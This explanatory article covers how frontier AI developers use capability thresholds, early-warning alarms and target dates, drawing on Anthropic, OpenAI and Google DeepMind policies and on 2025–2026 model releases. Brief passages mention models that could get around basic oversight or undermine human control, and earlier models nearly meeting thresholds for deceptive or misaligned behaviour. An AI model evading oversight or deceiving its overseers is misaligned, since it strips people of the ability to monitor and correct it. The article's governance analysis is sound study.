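# Capability thresholds and target dates in planning for frontier AI

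## What capability thresholds and target dates are, and where they came from

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have to prepare for abilities their models do not yet have, without knowing when those abilities will arrive. Some tie their plans to the abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the maker of the Claude models, without setting a date, to keeping a named set of protections on any system that could significantly help people with, say, undergraduate science degrees to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Other plans name a month, as in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which restates the ChatGPT maker's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

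Anthropic's promise depends on a capability threshold, a described level of AI ability at which an organisation has said it will act. OpenAI's promise sets a target date. A single document often contains both. For example, the same Anthropic policy also requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, whatever its models can do by then. The report sets out the company's evidence about the dangers of its models.

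### The parts of a threshold

A threshold starts from a risk pathway, an account of how an ability could lead to harm. For biological weapons, the account is roughly that few people have the expertise to make one and fewer still would want to, but a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the lack of expertise as an obstacle.

A threshold also includes a description of the level. Anthropic's wording ("basic technical backgrounds") can be interpreted in many ways. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the approach in 2023 and later led a rewrite of Anthropic's policy, was more exact in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His example is a malicious person with a college education, no relevant experience, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model reaches the level if its advice would give that person a substantial chance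 of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

Then someone has to test for it. The ideal experiment would hand novices some basic equipment and the model, give a control group the equipment alone, and count how many in each group produced a weapon. Nobody can run that. Karnofsky describes several cheaper substitutes:

- laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen
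- trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel, to find out where advice helps most
- plain question-and-answer tests in biology and chemistry, which were the most common method in 2024

Answering quiz questions is much easier than building a weapon, so a bad score is decent evidence that a model is below the threshold. The field calls that judgement a rule-out. A bad score can still mislead if testers prompted the model poorly. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model is above the threshold, and the model may also have memorised similar questions.

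Careful developers therefore act before they have proof that a model is dangerous. They run early-warning evaluations, which are tests that a model should pass some time before it reaches the dangerous level, and respond when it passes them. The gap they leave between that point and the dangerous level is called a safety buffer.

A threshold also needs a response, usually a list of safeguards, or measures that lower the risk. Anthropic's list for the weapons threshold includes classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the protections, and security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could remove the model's refusals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead varies the response by capability level. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards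 before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold work for the company that would bear the consequences if it had. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs.

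A threshold and its response together make up an if-then commitment, which takes the form "if a model reaches this capability, then we will have these safeguards or stop."

### Forecasts, targets and deadlines

People mix up three kinds of date. A forecast date is when someone expects a capability to arrive. A target date is when someone aims to achieve it. A deadline is when a duty takes effect, regardless of what has happened by then.

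OpenAI's research goals show how easily forecasts and targets are confused. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, used the language of a forecast in October 2025 when he said it was "plausible" that the company would have an AI research intern by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him using the language of a target, calling the AI researcher planned for March 2028 "our goal". The Information reported both dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

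The difference between a forecast and a target matters when the date arrives. If a forecast fails, somebody misjudged the pace of progress. A company can miss a target for the same reason or because it deliberately slowed down, and outsiders can reasonably ask whether it should have had that target at all.

Deadlines are easier to check than capability thresholds. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in France. This deadline applied even if their models had not improved.

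A developer that sets a target date also has to describe the ability it is aiming for. OpenAI had to define its research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and then measure whether it had built one. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had.

### What each kind of plan is good for

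Thresholds are attractive largely because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can agree to the same one. Someone who expects such models next year will expect the safeguards then, while someone who thinks they are decades away, or impossible, will expect to pay for little more than some testing. Karnofsky makes this argument for governments as well as companies in his Carnegie Endowment paper.

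A company has work to do before any model meets a threshold, even if the threshold formally requires nothing until then. It has to run the tests, and it has to start on the safeguards early because each takes time to build. Karnofsky's description of a company that has made such a promise begins with a guess that the dangerous models are N years away, so that the security and misuse teams can hire. A company can therefore adopt a threshold without forecasting when models will meet it, but it will struggle to comply without a forecast.

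Dates are better suited to that sort of work because companies order chips, hire people and put up buildings on a schedule. OpenAI announced its two research dates alongside a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported. Safety teams can use dates too. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, and hopes that publishing them will force it to do work that competes with commercial priorities.

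A target date does not indicate what models will be able to do when it arrives. If capabilities come sooner than expected, a safeguard due next year will be late. If they come later, the company will have spent money and lost goodwill over a danger that has not appeared. A deadline can also make the work worse. Anthropic (2026), in its record of changes to the policy, describes finishing one round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval had ended. It then lengthened the interval to six months because it judged that rushing made the testing worse.

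Thresholds fail in a different way from target dates, because they depend on tests whose results get harder to interpret as models approach the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out such thresholds was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

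Thresholds also give a company a reason to avoid finding that it has crossed one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that crossing a threshold under the company's older policy would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare a crossing. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy that same month, when it dropped its commitment to pause.

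The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a blunter complaint. It describes thresholds that a worried person might have set in 2020, such as a pause if an AI system showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and points out that models have since met or nearly met them while development continued. No company had made those promises in 2020, so none were broken, but the essay is a fair warning that a threshold that sounds alarming in advance can come to seem ordinary once models reach it.

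Karnofsky also concedes that thresholds suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and that they can only cover dangers somebody has thought of.

### Where the idea came from

The threshold approach took shape in 2023 at METR, a nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state the level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. METR thought a good policy would cover limits, protections, evaluations, the response (including readiness to pause) and a way for outsiders to check that the company had kept its commitments.

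METR recognized the objection that careful companies would slow down while careless ones raced ahead, so it included an exception. A developer could continue if it thought its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. That condition is very demanding, and chief executives would probably be reluctant to meet it.

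Anthropic (2023), one of the companies METR had been advising, announced its policy on 19 September, a week before METR's post. In a later statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was the commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its capabilities outran its safety procedures. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework late in 2023, and Google DeepMind had its own framework by May 2024.

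That month the idea spread from three companies to sixteen. The Seoul signatories, announced on 21 May 2024, included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate mitigation, to monitor how close their models were to those thresholds, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. As the summit closed, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

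Karnofsky's paper followed in September 2024. Karnofsky credited the phrase "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper, but separated the idea from any one company's policy and treated it as something a regulator could enforce. Karnofsky sketched a path from voluntary policies to formal standards and audits, and then to regulation, perhaps within about two years. Both Karnofsky and METR thought that voluntary promises would not be enough in the long run. Some laws have since passed, but voluntary efforts continue. In October 2026 the White House and leading AI companies released another voluntary document, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed as a step toward self-regulation while listing questions it left open.

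### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The Seoul text lets companies define their thresholds by what a model can do or by how much risk it creates. The second kind, a risk threshold, is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will tolerate. Older industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For each plant, British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

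Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that AI companies should work out figures like these first and use them to set capability thresholds. Capability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues propose three steps: choose the tolerable level of risk, map how a model's capabilities could lead to the harm, and find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerable level.

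For example, suppose a regulator will let a model add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack, and ten groups attempt one each year. The model may then add about 1 in 100,000 to each group's chance of success, and the capability threshold should be set at the level of skill that would add that much. If a hundred groups are trying, the model may add only about 1 in 1,000,000 to each group's chance, even though the model is the same.

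A common unit of harm would also let a company compare its thresholds with one another. Otherwise, it may unknowingly set its cyberattack threshold at a far higher level of risk than its biology threshold. And a limit set in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

Risk thresholds, which limit risk directly, can't yet replace capability thresholds because nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers. A developer facing a numerical limit also has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Choosing the limit is hard as well. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the likelihood that established regulators tolerate ranges from one in a million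 to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without determining them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds when they make decisions.

Compute thresholds are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training compute is easy to measure and forecast, but it is a worse proxy for risk than capability is, so Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

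### What companies have adopted

By 9 December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted how many of these policies included each element.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
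| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A stated timing or frequency for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA are the three companies without capability thresholds. The low figure in the last row is worrying because a threshold is of little use if the tests underestimate what the model can do. The table records only whether an element is present, so it counts a firm promise and a vague intention the same. It also predates Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026.

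Frameworks from the sixteen original Seoul signatories were due at the French summit. Ten months later, METR's list included ten of the sixteen. The six missing were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

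## Google DeepMind's early-warning levels, and how much notice a threshold gives

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Google has since revised the framework three times. The February 2025 revision added a recommended security level for each threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025), and versions 3.0 and 3.1 followed in September 2025 and April 2026.

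How long the company has to prepare depends on the safety buffer between the framework's alarms and its danger levels.

### Critical levels and the alarms in front of them

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then look for the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes five of these levels.

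| Area | What a model at the critical level does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | 2+ |
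| Manipulation | Can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm as a result | 2+ |
| Speeding up AI research | Has already led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

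"Uplift" means extra help compared with what someone could do without generative AI. The security levels follow a scale that RAND, an American research institute, developed for protecting model weights. Google added level 2+, which consists of RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-funded groups outside government.

The first three definitions depend on expected harm, so a test score alone cannot show whether a model has met them. Someone also has to estimate how many attackers there are and how much damage they would do. Koessler and colleagues found the same difficulty with risk thresholds.

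The level for speeding up AI research has a different problem. It is a lagging indicator, because by the time AI progress has substantially accelerated, the ability that caused it has been at work for some time. Google does track its own research pace as well as test scores, because it reasons that no outsider will push its models harder at AI research than Google does.

Google's early-warning evaluations have an alert threshold for each level, set at the point where Google thinks a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. Test scores, expert opinion and other information can all count towards that threshold.

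When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how near the danger is and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist of safeguards, such as tighter security for the weights, training the model to refuse, monitoring, and checks on who is using it. If a model reaches the critical level, staff must also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body reviews the safety case before release. For the two AI-research levels, it also reviews risky uses inside the company.

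The response plan in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) allowed for additional tests when a model reached the alert threshold while still far from the critical level. Under version 3.1, Google may instead update the alert threshold if it judges the risk acceptable. That is sensible if the threshold was set too low, but Google could also change it to avoid an inconvenient alert, and the framework does not require Google to publish the old and new values.

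Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Unlike an alert threshold, which indicates that a model may soon be capable of severe harm, a tracked level marks a smaller harm that deserves its own response. There are two so far, one of which covers weapons and has almost the same wording as the critical level, with "significant" in place of "severe".

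The other tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can understand its own circumstances and get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Doubt alone is enough to put a model over this level, and Anthropic and OpenAI applied the same logic to biological weapons in 2025. Google then has to reassess the risk periodically and, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

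Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3.0 sharpened the critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. A note added to the page in April 2026 presents the tracked levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Narrowing the critical levels may have left those risks uncovered.

### When Gemini models came close

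Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. It did markedly better than earlier models on tests of cyberattack skills. At the time, a model would reach the critical level if its help with high-impact attacks could cut an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more. Google wrote in the model card, a short document on a model's abilities and limits, that the model had "passed our early warning alert threshold", as Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Google thought that revisions over the next few months might reach the critical level, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards.

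Outsiders learned of this late. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made at Seoul and elsewhere. A spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release. Google published a document weeks after the launch, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. When the public hears of a warning only after the product is on sale, only the company gets advance notice.

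Google reported far more thoroughly on Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced on 30 September 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages. Google wrote that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical level for cyberattacks, the critical level for weapons (for biological information), and the tracked level for stealth. It found that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, but that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved.

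A model that is approaching a critical level needs a response plan, and one that has reached it needs a safety case. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" that a model is "approaching" the level leaves it unclear which of the two is needed.

Google added safeguards against misuse and a system for monitoring AI agents, and it released the model in stages. Vetted cybersecurity specialists in its Fairwind Program got access first, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. Wide release followed in mid-October.

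About eighteen months separate the Gemini 2.5 Pro alarm from the Argon report, but Google rewrote the cyber level in between, replacing the tenfold cut in costs with "additional expected harm at severe scale". The gap therefore doesn't establish that the alarm gave at least that much notice. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay came from slower progress than Google feared and how much from the new definition.

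Gemini 4 Carbon was ready two weeks after Argon's wide release. It scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in real software, and 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can tell if a flaw is exploitable. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reported that both scores came from external evaluations, which Google said tested the model without guardrails. Like Argon, Carbon went first to a limited group of cyber defenders. Version 3.1 allows Google to skip the full assessment for a release to a small number of trusted testers if the responsible internal body finds the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with entries up to 5 November, had a card for Argon but none for Carbon.

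### How early the alarm has to sound

Every safeguard has a lead time, the time it takes to build once someone decides to. If that is twelve months, the warning has to come at least twelve months before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google's framework has no formula for how early the warning should come, but one is easy to derive if the ability grows exponentially.

Suppose the ability doubles every *T* months and the safeguard has a lead time of *L* months. During the lead time the ability doubles *L/T* times, so it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*L/T*</sup>. Working backwards from the dangerous level gives the highest level at which the alarm can safely be set:

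alarm level = danger level ÷ 2<sup>(lead time ÷ doubling time)</sup>

Putting a number on the notice a threshold gives requires an ability that somebody has measured over several years. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models had time horizons of up to about 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

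If the danger level were, hypothetically, 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, models would need roughly 2.6 doublings, or 9.5 months, to reach it from 27 hours. A safeguard that takes twelve months to put in place needs 3.3 doublings of warning, a factor of ten, so the warning should have come at about 17 hours. Models passed that point about two and a half months before they reached 27 hours, so a company that starts the safeguard at 27 hours would finish it that much too late.

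The company would have enough time if growth were slower. In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of around seven months, based on models released over the previous six years. At that pace, the alarm level is about 51 hours and the dangerous level is more than eighteen months away. The company could wait another six months before starting and still be on time.

A company that misjudges the growth rate can set a threshold carefully and still get too little notice. Suppose it needs twelve months' notice and sets the threshold at 51 hours because it expects doublings every seven months. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, it will get only about six months' notice. Measurement errors can also shorten the notice. If testers estimate a model's ability at half its true level, the company loses one doubling time.

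Time horizon is a proxy here for whichever capability matters. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model's ability to help a novice with a pathogen may grow faster, more slowly or in jumps. A company would need a growth curve for each of its thresholds, but for some it has only a few data points, from tests that it keeps replacing. The 27-hour figure also describes public models, and a developer should be measuring its unreleased ones, which may be more capable.

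### Growth between two tests

Developers find out that a model has reached an early-warning level only when somebody runs the test. In the first version of its framework, Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's original 2023 policy used a fourfold increase and three months.

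Even in three months, a time horizon of 27 hours grows to 48 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, and to 36 hours if it doubles every seven months.

The compute rule is looser still. If effective compute grew tenfold a year (an invented figure), a sixfold increase would take a little over nine months. In that time, the time horizon would go from 27 hours to about 163 at METR's current rate. The three-month rule is the one that offers protection, because a company that relied on the compute rule alone could test its model today, find it well short of the 167-hour danger level, and not test again until it had nearly reached that level.

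To allow for the worst case, in which a model passes the alarm level the day after a test, a company should add the interval between tests to the lead time before working out the alarm level.

| For a 167-hour danger level and a 12-month safeguard | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the danger level from 27 hours | 9.5 months | 18.4 months |
| Alarm level with constant testing | 17 hours | 51 hours |
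| Alarm level with a test every 3 months | 9 hours | 38 hours |
| Alarm level with a test every 6 months | 5 hours | 28 hours |

Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six so that it could make the tests better. At the faster growth rate, a six-month interval requires an early-warning threshold little more than half as high as a three-month interval would.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework sets no fixed interval between assessments. Google does a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions that are materially more capable. Quicker checks after each round of post-training help staff decide whether a version needs a full assessment. Google may also test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress is reducing the safety buffer.

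Tying tests to releases works well when releases are frequent, as they have been lately. The model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro came out three months apart, and those for versions 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 of the smaller Flash model came out about three weeks apart in the summer of 2026. Tying tests to releases works less well for a model that staff use internally for months before anyone outside the company sees it.

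A bigger problem is that Google's buffer is designed to cover only the interval between tests. The glossary describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next assessment. This doesn't cover the lead time, which in the example above is four times as long as a three-month interval.

Google partly addresses this by applying some safeguards throughout a model's life and, where appropriate, before a model reaches a level. But it reserves the right to choose the specific safeguards only once a model gets there, because it cannot always foresee what will be suitable. This may be fine for misuse filters, which a company can probably adapt in weeks. A marginal warning would be almost useless, however, for security level 4, which may involve isolating the weights and strengthening data centres.

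### False alarms and missed crossings

Earlier alarms may be safer, but a company that set them far too low would build safeguards that nobody needs yet, slow down its own researchers and turn away legitimate users. After a few false alarms, staff would also stop taking the next one seriously. If the company misses a crossing, however, a dangerous model is in use, or its weights are stolen, before the protections exist.

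The right buffer depends on how much worse a missed crossing would be than a false alarm. If it would be 99 times as bad, it is worth starting the safeguard as soon as the chance of needing it within the lead time exceeds 1 percent. If the two would be equally bad, the company can wait until the chance is 50 percent.

The same reasoning applies when the growth rate is uncertain. Suppose a company is 90 percent confident that the doubling time is seven months, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 3.6 months. Setting the alarm at 51 hours will probably give the right amount of notice, but there is a 10 percent chance that the company will have a dangerous model and no safeguard for nearly six months. Setting it at 17 hours removes that risk, but if the doubling time is seven months, the safeguard will be finished more than eleven months before it is needed.

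The lower alarm is the better choice if a month without a needed safeguard does more than about 17 times as much harm as a month of having it too early. The difference might not be that large for an office security rule. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, it is probably much larger, so a company facing that danger should plan for the growth rate it thinks unlikely.

Google makes a rougher version of this tradeoff in its security recommendations. It recommends only level 2+ for cyberattack capabilities because defenders can automate too, and because it thinks stricter security would probably hinder innovation more than is warranted. For a model that could automate AI research, it recommends level 4 and accepts substantial drawbacks.

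The balance between false alarms and missed crossings is harder to trust when a company sets it alone. The company bears the burden of its own false alarms, while most of the harm from a missed crossing falls on other people, so it will tend to choose a smaller buffer than the public would want. Newman and colleagues argue on similar grounds that government, academia and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds.

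### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have been living with a threat of unknown date for much longer. A large enough quantum computer would break much of the encryption in common use, and nobody knows when one will exist. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test for whether an organisation should be worried. Let *X* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *Y* the number of years it needs to switch to encryption that resists quantum computers, and *Z* the number of years until such a computer arrives. If

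*X* + *Y* > *Z*

the organisation is already too late for some of its data. A hospital whose records must stay private for ten years, and which needs five years to switch, is in trouble if the computer arrives within fifteen. The *X* is there because spies can copy encrypted records today and read them later.

*Y* is a lead time, and its rule is the same as the one for capability thresholds, but in years instead of doublings. *X* also has a counterpart, because thieves who copy a model's weights this year can still use them in five years, when better tools may get more out of them. Security therefore has to be in place before the model looks dangerous.

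The important difference is that an AI company has some control over *Z*, whereas a hospital cannot affect when quantum computers arrive. The company can delay its own dangerous model by not training or releasing it, but it cannot delay its rivals' models.

An event in December 2026 showed how *Z* can change. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. Both still brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

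Someone who estimated *Z* by following progress in quantum hardware would not have foreseen this. Organisations that had already switched have little left to do about these weaknesses. Those that were waiting for a clearer sign can now only try to shorten *Y*, and they cannot protect anything their adversaries have already copied. The case is a good reason to leave room in the buffer for dangers from sources nobody was monitoring.

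### Who judges that a level has been reached

The main criticism of Google's framework is that nearly every step depends on Google's own judgment. A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, makes this criticism in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, while approving of the tracked levels and the stricter security. Google promises to involve outside experts only "as needed", without saying when, in what role or with what information, whereas Anthropic has committed to outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

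The reviewer also finds the new tracked levels vague. Google does not explain how significant harm from a weapon differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level. The reviewer considers the stealth level arguably the most important one to get right.

A new section on governance, one short paragraph long, assigns responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" but does not specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Elsewhere, Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves new models, but does not explain how the forum decides.

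The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, sees all three leading companies drifting the same way, toward running many tests and then forming an overall view. This works if the people in charge take safety seriously and fails completely if they are only pretending to. He thinks the companies' practical decisions have been reasonable so far, but that none of them will commit to anything. After the earlier Gemini 3 release, he also objected that Google had not named its outside testers, who could have confirmed the basic facts.

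Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be somewhat subjective because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. It says safeguards should be in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", and expects the framework to change substantially as it learns more. Google can also point to the Argon report's sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. In the report, Google says it disclosed more than before because capabilities are advancing quickly and the public deserves more transparency.

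This argument has some merit. A rigid score would have been obsolete within a year, and a company that has to explain its judgement over 217 pages gives critics plenty of material to examine. But Google could easily publish each alert threshold before testing a model, along with the time needed to put the corresponding safeguards in place. Readers could then check whether the threshold gives enough notice.

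Google's other defence is that some safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. The framework therefore lets Google consider competitors' models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Google reasons that if an equally capable model with weaker protections is already public, releasing its own adds little danger. That is correct for one company considered alone, but every company can make the same argument about the others. If they all do, the industry's standard falls to that of its least careful company.

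## Biological-weapons thresholds in 2025: acting because a crossing could not be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. These were the first major launches to change because of a biological-weapons threshold. Neither company had established that its model had crossed the threshold, but each added the protections because it could not rule that out.

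### What the two thresholds said

Anthropic sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It had released every earlier model under ASL-2, which mainly meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic measured that help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023.

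OpenAI's "High" level covered models that could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. Both companies focused their testing on biology, where they thought the outcomes could be worst.

Both definitions depend on what a person could achieve with the model's help, which tests of the model alone cannot determine. In its system card for Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic said it did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theory. Most of the experts it surveyed thought such skill was important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. If they are right, a model that writes good plans is dangerous; otherwise, a model with the same test scores adds much less risk.

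### Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which compares the results of people who have a model with those of people who don't. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, which Anthropic chose for comparison because the internet is the easiest alternative for someone without the model. The others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

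The control group scored 25 percent on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. A group using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42 percent, an uplift of 1.70 times. Every participant made critical errors.

In its analysis, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable and an uplift of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 fell within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

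That was a reasonable reading of a weak test. The control group averaged 25 percent, so even perfect scores from everyone using the model would have produced only a fourfold uplift, and the trial could not have registered a fivefold one. The groups were also small. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on each average, and at the extremes the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times.

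The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, with five attempts | Below 50% rules the model out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Multiple-choice virology questions | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above the line, as an earlier model already was |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
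| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Sonnet 4's results suggest that the decision took considerable judgement. The model scored 55 and 64 percent on the virology tasks. Both scores were above the rule-out line, in a range that Anthropic said called for further evaluation. Anthropic still concluded from the evidence as a whole that the model was below the threshold, and released it under ASL-2.

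Few companies had even this much evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers that July and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. The other six included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### OpenAI's evidence on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI warned in June 2025 that it expected its coming models to reach its High capability threshold in biology. It said it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*. On 17 July it classed ChatGPT agent as High, though it stated in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

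OpenAI relied on question sets and expert opinion. On 350 virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, all of which beat the average human score of 40 percent. On 108 questions about fixing laboratory protocols, it beat every earlier model but scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a clearer gain on ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

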